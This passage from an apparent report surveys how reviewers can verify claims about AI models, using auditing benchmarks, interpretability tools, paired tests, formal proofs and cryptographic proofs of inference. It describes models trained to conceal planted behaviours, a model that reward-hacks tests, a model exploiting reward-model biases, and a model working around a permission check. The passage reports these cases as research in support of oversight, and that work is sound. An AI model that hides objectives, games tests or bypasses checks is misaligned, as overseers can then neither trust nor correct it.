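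The prompt with features also told Qwen3-14B that it was a security analyst, while the prompt without them did not. This difference probably mattered little, since a single feature gave no gain, but a strict test of uplift would change only the evidence.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A *planted behaviour* is one that researchers train into a test model so that they can score auditors on finding it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 of them in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others depend on the circumstances: one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

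Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to show one of 14 behaviours, using either conversations that showed the behaviour or documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to admit to it, which produced 56 models. They report that the models trained on documents confessed in response to about half of the test prompts before this secrecy training, and about 2 per cent after the stronger method.

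Claude Haiku 4.5 was the auditor. It could talk to the audited model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had a tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts for every model and set-up, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

| What the auditor had besides conversation | Success rate |
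|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three black-box techniques, with the auditor writing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same techniques, with another model writing prompts in bulk | 51.6–58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

(The first version of the results, from March 2026, gave about 37 per cent for conversation alone and over 50 per cent for the best tools.)

The three black-box techniques are forcing the first words of the model's reply, having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue plain text outside any conversation. These techniques don't require looking at the model's activations, but they can't be used in an ordinary chat window. They helped only when another model wrote up to 100 prompts at a time and the auditor read the results.

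Five of the tools worked on the model's internals: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes. In models with weaker secrecy training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent when the models had learned from documents, and barely changed it when they had learned from conversations. In models with stronger secrecy training, the tools lowered the average success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

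Internal tools made a large difference in one case, a set of models that argued against regulating AI. On the version trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The autoencoder had shown features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. Finding the bias did not require looking inside the model, however, since two of the bulk black-box tools each found it in 15 of 16 attempts.

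### Good evidence that went unused

The output of some tools pointed to the planted behaviour, but the auditor did no better with those tools. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and found three reasons for it.

The auditor often made little use of the tool. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered plain text completion, the auditor never tried it. When it could choose the first words of the model's reply, it often picked words the model would probably have used anyway.

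Misleading output also wasted its time. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor investigated those instead.

The auditor might not understand a relevant clue. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A board member given that label would probably have done no better.

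Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as auditors become more capable. Until then, showing that a tool's output contains the answer does not show that an auditor will find it.

### Auditors with a verbalizer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on the chocolate-recommending model from Anthropic's auditing game. Three of four human teams had succeeded in that game. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the earlier game. To succeed, it had to show that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

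Anthropic had already tested an AI auditor on this game in 2025, giving it a chat window, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data. The auditor won 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. Running many auditors in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42 per cent. Sparse autoencoders helped in those tests only if they had been trained on the same invented documents that taught the model about the biases. An auditor examining a real model can't count on having such an autoencoder.

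Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text without those documents. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, auditors with the natural language autoencoder but no training data found the root cause in 12 per cent of attempts, while auditors limited to conversation or a sparse autoencoder almost never did. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read in descriptions of its activations that this was a known reward-model bias.

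This is a real improvement, and the auditor achieved it without the training data, which outside reviewers rarely get. But seven out of eight attempts failed. If ten auditors worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72 per cent. A board would then have ten reports, with about one correct on average, and would need some way to tell which.

The set-up also favoured the verbalizer because the researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalizers trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned some of the individual habits but not reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have had no particular reason to choose the earlier layer.

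Auditors with access to all of the training data also won more often if they had the verbalizer. When they had only the part that contained the invented documents, they usually found those documents almost immediately by searching, and the verbalizer added nothing. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found in any set-up, but it helped them connect a habit they had already seen to the reason for it.

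### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (August 2026), runs a model on prompts taken mostly from real chatbot conversations. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, picks out surprising responses and tries to explain them by editing the prompt, having the model answer the edited prompt 30 times, and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

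One investigation concerned the animation script that Gemma-3-27B had explained wrongly. The script's function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The table shows how often Gemma got the range wrong under different versions of the prompt.

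| Version of the prompt | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original, with the names "max" and "min" | 87% (26 of 30) |
| The function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment added to explain what each number does | 73% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |
| Names changed to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |

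Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, and a comment stating what the numbers did helped only a little. The names mattered most. The more strongly they suggested an upper and lower limit, the more often Gemma made the mistake. The investigator reached this explanation without looking at any activations.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into questions for other judges. Each question contains a behaviour, an edit, and the claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They dropped claims that fell in between, so random variation across 30 answers is unlikely to have produced many wrong labels. For example, renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that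 edit is true. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought each of them worth testing.

The researchers then removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the result didn't repeat. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, roughly half of them true. An AI judge read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five requests to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The scores below show how often a judge gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

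| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any judge's verdicts, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and with all 4,433 original claims about Gemma. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't improve the verdicts either.

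### Why the tools did not help

The judges considered the tools' output, and sometimes it helped. Karvonen and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, in the randomNum case, the verbalizer's output described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which made it easier to predict that the names were the cause.

At other times it misled them. In one transcript, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The verbalizer's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. With these descriptions, the judge concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it stopped the behaviour. With the transcript alone, the judge had noticed that the name appeared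 only in that setting.

When the verbalizer changed Opus 4.8's yes-or-no answer, the new answer was that the edit would have no effect in more than four-fifths of cases. Accuracy on the false claims rose from 74 to 81 per cent, but accuracy on the true ones fell from 73 to 63 per cent. An auditor of a hiring model whose answers shifted in the same way would more often dismiss a real influence, such as an applicant's age.

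The output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. The descriptions that the judge had requested explicitly named the detail as the cause in three cases (0.6 per cent). Checking the descriptions of every token in the transcript raised the figure to 1.2 per cent. Weaker hints appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, so they contained some information, but nearly all of it was already in the transcript. Adding the hints to the judge's estimates improved the score by only 0.001.

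Guo and colleagues' proof doesn't explain this failure, because the judges didn't know Gemma's weights. Its activations could in principle have given them information that the transcript didn't. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a cause may not be visible in activations without the weights or a circuit, or that the activations do contain it but current tools don't extract it.

They did not test tools that change activations, such as patching, because using these would come close to running the experiment that the judge had to predict. The result therefore covers only methods that read a model's internal state without changing it.

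Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to predict how edits would affect their own answers, and both roughly matched Opus 4.8 reading the transcript. But a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well as Qwen3-8B did. Researchers who trained models to write feature labels, by contrast, did find signs that models have privileged access to their own internals.

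### The case for keeping the tools in safety reports

Anthropic often uses such tools in its safety reports, and Karvonen and colleagues defend the practice with reservations. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic and helped develop natural language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want a negative result and some reason to soften one.

Their main defence is that the test only approximates real use. Anyone who can run the model can try an edit and see what it does, but safety reports use interpretability for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. A model may represent what it is doing more clearly when it writes code to fool a grader. Investigators can also concentrate on unusually specific or surprising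 descriptions, which may be more informative than average.

These are possible reasons why the tools might work elsewhere, but they aren't evidence that the tools do. Karvonen and colleagues concede that the tools' failure on simple, checkable causes is not encouraging for cases that are harder to check.

Defenders of evidence from inside a model also argue that safety reports often describe what a model believed, rather than what would have changed its behaviour. A report might say that a model viewed its way around a permission check as legitimate. The defenders acknowledge that such a statement usually implies a claim about causes. It would reassure a board only if the model would have stopped had it seen the workaround as illegitimate, and reading the model's activations provides limited evidence of that. Investigators also often take these readings after the model has acted, so a reading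 may show that the model represents a past deception, rather than that it intended to deceive.

Most case studies in safety reports also lack the comparison that defines uplift, which is with a judge who has read only the transcript, so nobody can tell how much the tool contributed. In the browser-game example from Anthropic's report, the record already showed that the model couldn't run code, so a reader could have inferred the verbalizer's phrase "never actually ran it in the session" without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that reports should separate what the transcript shows from what only the tools revealed. Until the tools do better on tests like theirs, they would treat causal claims based on the tools as no more than "suggestive evidence".

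### Planted causes and natural ones

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier successes mainly to how the behaviours arose. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour tends to leave content in its activations that is unrelated to the prompt. If a model is writing an omelette recipe and its activations concern the biases of reward models, an auditor only has to notice the mismatch. The cause of a natural behaviour is often in the prompt, as with the names "max" and "min". The activations reflect those names, but anyone can also read the names in the transcript.

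If this is right, results on planted behaviours will tend to overstate how well a tool explains natural ones. Yet tools can't always find a planted behaviour. In *AuditBench*, internal tools clearly helped with only one of the four kinds of training, and made results worse with two. A hidden objective that arose naturally might leave obvious traces or none, and researchers can't easily test this because they would need an example whose objective they already knew.

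The auditors and judges also had different tasks. An auditor in *AuditBench* starts with no idea what is wrong, so even a vague clue about where to look can be valuable, and the auditor can check it in conversation. A judge in CHIVE receives a specific hypothesis and decides whether it is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend natural language autoencoders mainly for generating hypotheses, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this requires a special tool once someone has seen the behaviour. They took four cases that the autoencoders had helped to explain, such as replies in Russian to English messages, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. Each model attempted each case ten times, and in at least six of those attempts, the model's first three guesses included the cause found with the autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the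 descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

A board investigating a known incident can probably find possible explanations easily. Choosing between them is harder, and the evidence from CHIVE suggests that tools that read activations don't yet help with that.

### From AI judges to human ones

Language models were the judges in all of these tests of internal tools. Anthropic says it uses them because people can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for reliable statistics. An AI auditor can start again from the same point as often as researchers like.

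Some of the results should also apply to human judges. If a description leaves out the cause of a behaviour, an official won't find the cause there. A person also can't do better with a given signal than an ideal judge could.

AI judges differed in how well they used the evidence. With the transcript alone, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar scores, but access to the natural language autoencoder lowered GPT-5.5's score by 0.007 and Gemini's by 0.139. Because the effect varied so much between two language models, it is hard to guess how such access would affect a board member's judgment.

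People might benefit more than these judges did, because a lay reader would probably score well below 0.81 on transcripts full of code and so have more room to improve. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weaker AI judges predict more accurately but misled stronger ones. The explanations were confidently worded, specific and often wrong, so they may have helped only judges whose own guesses were even less accurate.

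People might also benefit less, because a judge in CHIVE could request up to 160 descriptions of activations for a single claim, far more than most board members would read. But Anthropic found that its 2025 AI auditors sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person would not. It warns against drawing firm conclusions about which tools would help human auditors.

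## What a reviewer can check without understanding the mechanism

People can often verify a claim they don't understand, and mathematicians have done this a lot recently. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by its models, which spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45 per cent of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

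*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the fundamental rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking because there are too many steps for a person. Someone who doesn't know the subject can still download such a proof and run the checker to learn whether every step follows.

Reviewers do have to read the theorem. Proofs and Prompts gives the example of a theorem that no fraction, multiplied by itself, equals exactly 2. A reader can skip the technical code that proves it, but if the theorem had said "whole number" instead of "fraction", the checker would have accepted an easy proof of a much weaker fact. According to Lean's manual, a check is meaningful only if the formal statement means what people think it means and the libraries it relies on are sound. For high-stakes cases, the manual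 recommends a tool called comparator. The person who needs the answer writes the theorem, someone else supplies the proof, and comparator confirms that the proof is valid and proves that exact theorem.

The proof a computer checks can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the English proof it was supposed to verify. The formal theorem is still proved, but someone who studies the English version to learn why it is true might be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

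Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, advises running further tests on any Lean code written by AI, and notes that nobody has yet done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. Lean's checker had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false proof through, which its developers described in August. Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the essay in Proofs and Prompts, believes results checked in Lean but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority". He wouldn't say he knows a result until he has studied it.

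Reviewers of AI systems can usually live without that kind of knowledge. What they need is a counterpart to the checker.

### Claims and their checks

Reviewers need precise claims, because nobody can check one as vague as "the model treats applicants fairly". Anyone who can query the model can test a claim such as "changing only the postcode changes fewer than 1 per cent of decisions". The table lists claims that a safety report or a supplier might make, worded about as precisely as a reviewer should demand.

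| Claim | Check | Who can run it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is complete and comes from the named model | Cryptographic proof or hardware attestation, with the number of runs fixed in advance | Anyone, once the provider supplies the evidence | Whether the model behaved well, and why |
| A behaviour has a stated rate | Count it in a random sample of real inputs | Anyone with a complete record or the ability to query the model | New kinds of input, and failures that nobody noticed |
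| An input factor matters | Compare pairs of inputs that differ only in that factor | Anyone who can query the model | How the factor has its effect |
| A label predicts new cases | Predict from the label which new texts will activate the feature | The reviewer predicts; someone with white-box access runs the texts | Whether the feature affects the output |
| Altering a feature changes the output as forecast | Write the forecast down, then alter the feature | Someone with white-box access; the reviewer compares the forecast with the result | Whether the feature has this role in normal use |
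| A tool finds planted behaviours | Blind test on models with and without them | A laboratory that trains the test models; the reviewer checks the arithmetic | Behaviours that nobody planted |
| No harmful mechanism exists | No complete check | Nobody, for current language models | Nearly everything that matters |

The checks establish very different things, and a reviewer can easily assume that a report that passes one has also passed another. For instance, proof that a test ran on the named model is not evidence that the test was any good.

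### Four hundred pairs of applications

In a hypothetical paired test, an auditor submits each of 400 applications to a hiring model twice, once with a postcode from a rich district and once with a postcode from a poor one, and changes nothing else. The model makes the same decision in 364 pairs. In 28 pairs it accepts only the version with the rich district's postcode, and in 8 it accepts only the version with the poor district's postcode.

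Only the 36 flips bear on whether the model favours one district. If the postcode made no difference and the flips were random variation in the model's output, each would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The usual calculation, McNemar's test, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

z = (28 − 8) / √(28 + 8) = 20/6 ≈ 3.33

By convention, a value above about 2 or below about −2 is statistically significant. If each result were a fair coin toss, the exact probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.12 per cent, or about 1 in 840.

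The size of the effect is a separate matter. The poor postcode lowered the acceptance rate by 20/400, or 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of

0.05 ± 1.96 · √(36 − 20²/400) / 400

which runs from about 2 to 8 points.

A reviewer should ask how many other details the auditor tried. With 20 harmless details, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, if the tests are independent. A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent by 20, which gives a threshold of 0.25 per cent, and the postcode result would still be significant at that level.

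The auditor should also send some identical pairs, to see how often the decision changes when the input doesn't. A model may choose its words at random. Even if it doesn't, Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable*, arithmetic on graphics processors can give different results depending on which requests a server groups together. If 400 identical pairs produced no flips, the postcode probably changed the decision in all 36 cases, including the 8 where the poor district did better. If they produced 16 flips, perhaps the postcode caused only the surplus of 20.

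McNemar's test can miss an influence that works in both directions. With 18 flips each way, z would be zero, but if identical pairs never flipped, 36 applicants would have received a different decision because of their address.

Because the auditor changed only the postcode, the 28 and the 8 are good evidence that it influenced decisions on applications like these. A reviewer cannot tell from these counts how the model used the postcode. The model might treat it as a sign of ethnicity or income, use it to estimate the journey to work, or have learned that people hired in the past came from certain districts. Any of these could produce the same counts.

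Testing more pairs can rule out some explanations. The auditor could choose two districts equally far from the office but with different populations. If the flips persisted, the journey to work would be an unlikely explanation, and the auditor would have learned this without looking at any activations. The manager might not care which explanation is right. An employer who doesn't want addresses to count can remove them from the model's input and repeat the test, perhaps varying the names of schools this time, since a school's name can reveal the district.

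### Nine out of ten

In a second invented example, a tool reads a model's activations and raises an alarm if it detects a hidden behaviour. A laboratory trains ten models with planted behaviours and ten without. The tool flags nine of the models with planted behaviours and three of those without.

Ten models are very few. The lower end of the exact 95 per cent interval is the detection rate p at which nine or more successes would have only a 2.5 per cent chance:

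10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 0.555. The upper end comes from 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.997. The result is therefore compatible with a tool that catches anywhere from just over half of planted behaviours to nearly all of them. For the three false alarms, the interval runs from 7 to 65 per cent.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the models a board will ever review have such a behaviour, and take the measured rates at face value. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

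| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Clean | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 330 alarms are correct, about 14 per cent. A board that had heard "it catches nine out of ten" would probably expect closer to 90 per cent. The absence of an alarm is more useful, because it lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent (5 in 670).

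In the laboratory's own test, 9 of the 12 alarms were right, because half of the models had a planted behaviour. Clean models are far more common among those that reviewers see, so most alarms there come from clean models. If only 1 per cent of reviewed models had a hidden behaviour, about 3 per cent of the same tool's alarms would be right. Nobody knows the real percentage of models with a hidden behaviour, so a reviewer should repeat the calculation for several possible values.

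The small sample makes the 14 per cent figure very uncertain. With the worst ends of both intervals, 4 per cent of alarms would be right, slightly worse than picking models at random. With the best ends, 44 per cent would be right. At a base rate of 5 per cent, a tool that catches nine in ten would need a false-alarm rate below 4.7 per cent for half of its alarms to be right. By the rule of three, establishing that rate takes more than 60 clean models without a false alarm.

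Suppliers have an obvious reason to test on models where there is something to find. Even a good public benchmark may not measure false alarms. Every model that Sheshadri and colleagues built for *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the success rates can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Those rates also varied with the training method, and a detector's score of nine out of ten could also change if the laboratory planted the behaviours differently.

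### Writing the forecast down first

A reviewer can judge the result of testing a claim about a feature without white-box access, though running the test usually requires it. An expert who claims to know what a feature does can state in advance what will happen when someone alters it. The forecast should specify the feature, the prompts, the size of the change and the results that would count against it. The expert gives the forecast to the reviewer before someone runs the experiment, and the reviewer then compares it with the resulting text.

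It matters that the prediction comes before the result, because an expert can nearly always explain a result after seeing it. In the experiment on how Haiku adds 36 and 59, the answer of 98 fitted the researchers' explanation, but nobody outside the team can tell whether they would have predicted it. For the other digit, a reviewer with a written prediction of 92 could have marked it wrong when the model answered 91, without understanding circuits.

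An expert who doesn't want to reveal the forecast yet can publish its *hash*, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the text. Changing even a comma produces a different hash. When the expert later reveals the forecast, the reviewer runs the same program to check whether anybody has altered it.

A reviewer also needs something to compare a good record of forecasts with. Suppose an expert predicts whether each of 20 changes will make an answer more likely, less likely or neither. Random guessing would get about seven right, but a colleague who had never looked inside the model might get 14, since anyone would expect suppressing a feature labelled "Texas" to make "Austin" less likely. If the expert gets 15, knowledge of the internals has added little. Judges in the CHIVE experiments did well at a similar task with only the transcript, so this is a demanding comparison.

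Even an accurate forecast may not show what a feature normally does. Turning a "refusal" feature up far enough could make a model refuse almost anything, even if its ordinary refusals come from elsewhere in the network. If a board wants to know why a model refused a particular request, a more useful forecast is that the model will comply with that request when the feature is turned off. If it complies, the feature mattered in that case. If it still refuses, either the expert was wrong or another part of the network does the same job.

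Reviewers can test labels in much the same way, and their knowledge of the subject helps. A hiring manager given a feature labelled "gaps in employment" could write short CVs with gaps due to redundancy, illness, travel and childcare, and others with no gap. The manager would predict that every gap activates the feature, and someone with access to the model would run the CVs through it. If the feature responded only to childcare, as in the earlier invented example, the manager would learn within minutes that the label was too broad.

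### Proofs from a known mechanism

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input, whereas tests and forecasts cover only the cases that somebody tries. Some researchers use knowledge of a network's mechanism to construct such proofs.

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the errors. This requires no understanding of the mechanism, but it becomes infeasible as the number of possible inputs grows. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies very small networks that pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, which a computer can test. With 20 numbers, there are more than 10³⁶, which is too many to test.

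Knowing the mechanism reduces the checking a proof requires. Suppose the network's attention picks out the largest number and the rest of the network copies it to the output. Roughly, the proof can then check how strongly attention prefers the larger number in each of the 64 × 64 possible pairs, and whether the network copies each number correctly. These few thousand checks replace the millions of runs, but they establish a lower limit on accuracy rather than the exact figure.

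*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a verifier program, V, that takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E and returns a guarantee:

accuracy ≥ V(θ, E)

The verifier calculates the guarantee from the actual weights, so a false explanation can produce a weak guarantee, such as "at least 0 per cent", but not a false one. Of the methods for networks, this comes closest to a proof checker like Lean. A reviewer would have to read what the program guarantees, but wouldn't have to understand the explanation or trust the person who wrote it.

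A reviewer can also judge which of two explanations is better by comparing the strength of the guarantees they lead to. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared explanations of networks trained on group operations, a type of calculation that includes addition on a clock face. An older explanation held that each neuron gives the same value for every input in a block, so the verifier should need to test only one input per block. A newer one described more of the structure. For one network, the newer explanation led to a guarantee of 100 per cent accuracy and the older one to a guarantee of 0 per cent. Both guarantees were true. The newer explanation gave useful guarantees for most of the networks tested.

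These methods have not scaled to models that anyone would need to review. Gross and colleagues used single-layer networks with no feed-forward part, and identified what they call structureless errors as a main obstacle. Because no explanation matches the weights exactly, the verifier has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out will push the answer in the worst possible direction, and these worst-case errors accumulate.

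*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how quickly this happens in a network with many layers. It uses a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but rebuilds the activations of several layers from one set of features. If ε(ℓ) is the largest possible error at layer ℓ, then

ε(ℓ) = K(ℓ) · ε(ℓ−1) + t(ℓ)

where K(ℓ) is the most that the layer could magnify a difference in its input, and t(ℓ) is the new error that arises there. If every layer could double an error, the limit would grow a thousandfold over ten layers. Real errors may partly cancel, but the proof can't assume that they do.

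The same study tested the idea on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The limit for the full model was too loose to guarantee anything, but the limits for single feed-forward layers were meaningful. Part of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders in which one feature dominates. Keeping only that feature preserved about 60 per cent of a feed-forward layer's performance, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. Researchers had to write earlier proofs by hand for each model and task. A crosscoder could eventually automate that work, but models such as Llama 3 70B are far larger, with about 2,000 times as many weights as the story model.

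Other recent guarantees are narrower. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs, such as all small alterations of an image, and demonstrates this on vision models. An official could not determine from this guarantee, or from the stability guarantee in *Certified Circuits*, whether a language model is safe to release.

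Larger proofs would still not show that a model "does not mislead its users", because nobody has yet written that property in a form that a verifier could work with. By contrast, "picks the largest number" has an exact meaning that a program can test.

### Proof that the test ran

All of these checks depend on testing the right model. A customer who sends a prompt to a company's server can't tell from the reply which model wrote it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the text in transit. An official who reads that a model passed 3,000 tests is likewise trusting that the developer ran them on that model.

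Cryptography can replace some of the trust reviewers place in a model's provider. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a hash. With each reply, it then supplies a proof that the committed weights generate that reply from that prompt. Reviewers can check the proof without access to the weights, and checking it takes much less work than producing it.

Until recently this was practical only for small models. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which its researchers built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token (Pogorelec,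 *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Solberg published Sable the same month. The table compares the three systems, which ran on different hardware.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over batches | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |
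| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds |

FlashProve needs about 72 times as much processor time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable needs 41 to 50 times the normal amount. A test involves far less computation than a public chatbot, for which this overhead may be prohibitive. With Sable, at 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving all 800 runs in the postcode example would cost about $51, occupy one graphics processor for 21 hours, and produce about 105 GiB of proofs. Most applications are shorter than 4,096 tokens, so the cost would probably be lower.

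As with Lean, a reviewer has to find out what the proof covers. Solberg explains that FlashProve by default proves only one token, the most probable one after a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard, but it wouldn't detect that someone had cut the reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including random draws and the decision to stop. But it doesn't hide the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs of the kind it produces would leak them, so it suits open models better than commercial ones.

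Both systems also prove the output of a modified model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original about the most probable next token 86.3 per cent of the time. Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen3-32B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The original solved 54 problems that the whole-number version missed, and the whole-number version solved 31 that the original missed. McNemar's test, used above for the postcodes, gives z = 23/√85 ≈ 2.5, so the loss of accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. A proven safety test of the whole-number version is direct evidence about the deployed model only if the company deploys that version.

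*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving the deployed model unchanged and checking random samples of its computation. With the default settings, however, a provider could still pass with just under half of the computation wrong or just under half of the tokens replaced. These settings are meant to catch wholesale cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work. So far, the system has proved replies from a model with 0.6 billion weights, in 450 seconds. Song also lists things the proof is not meant to cover, including whether the results an agent receives from outside tools are true.

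Training is harder to prove than a single reply. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) studies proofs of training for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Proving the parts of training it covers took 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token sample.

FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that their protocol is sound. But the system exists as a paper, a Lean version and the code that runs, and Pogorelec reports that the team won't promise that all three match, so someone has to read the Lean statements to find out.

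### Trusting a chip instead

Secure hardware is a cheaper option. A *trusted execution environment* is an area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and from the computer's owner. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how a remote reviewer can verify what is running there. The chip calculates a hash of the program it has loaded, combines it with a fresh number sent by the reviewer, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The fresh number prevents the provider from reusing an old signed result. If the hash matches that of the approved program, the reviewer has good evidence that this program started on a genuine chip.

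*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests. The developer loads a model into the protected area, the auditor loads the test, and the hardware signs the results for a public register. The developer doesn't see the questions and the auditor doesn't see the weights. A prototype ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls cryptographic proofs prohibitively expensive and describes such hardware as an efficient alternative.

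That efficiency depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer and a good deal of software. An attacker may also be able to exploit anything the hash doesn't include. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports an audit of six AI systems that run in secure hardware. In some cases, verification passed even though the model was the wrong one or nobody had checked the settings used to generate the text. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes an audit that found several vulnerabilities before the service launched, all of which Meta fixed.

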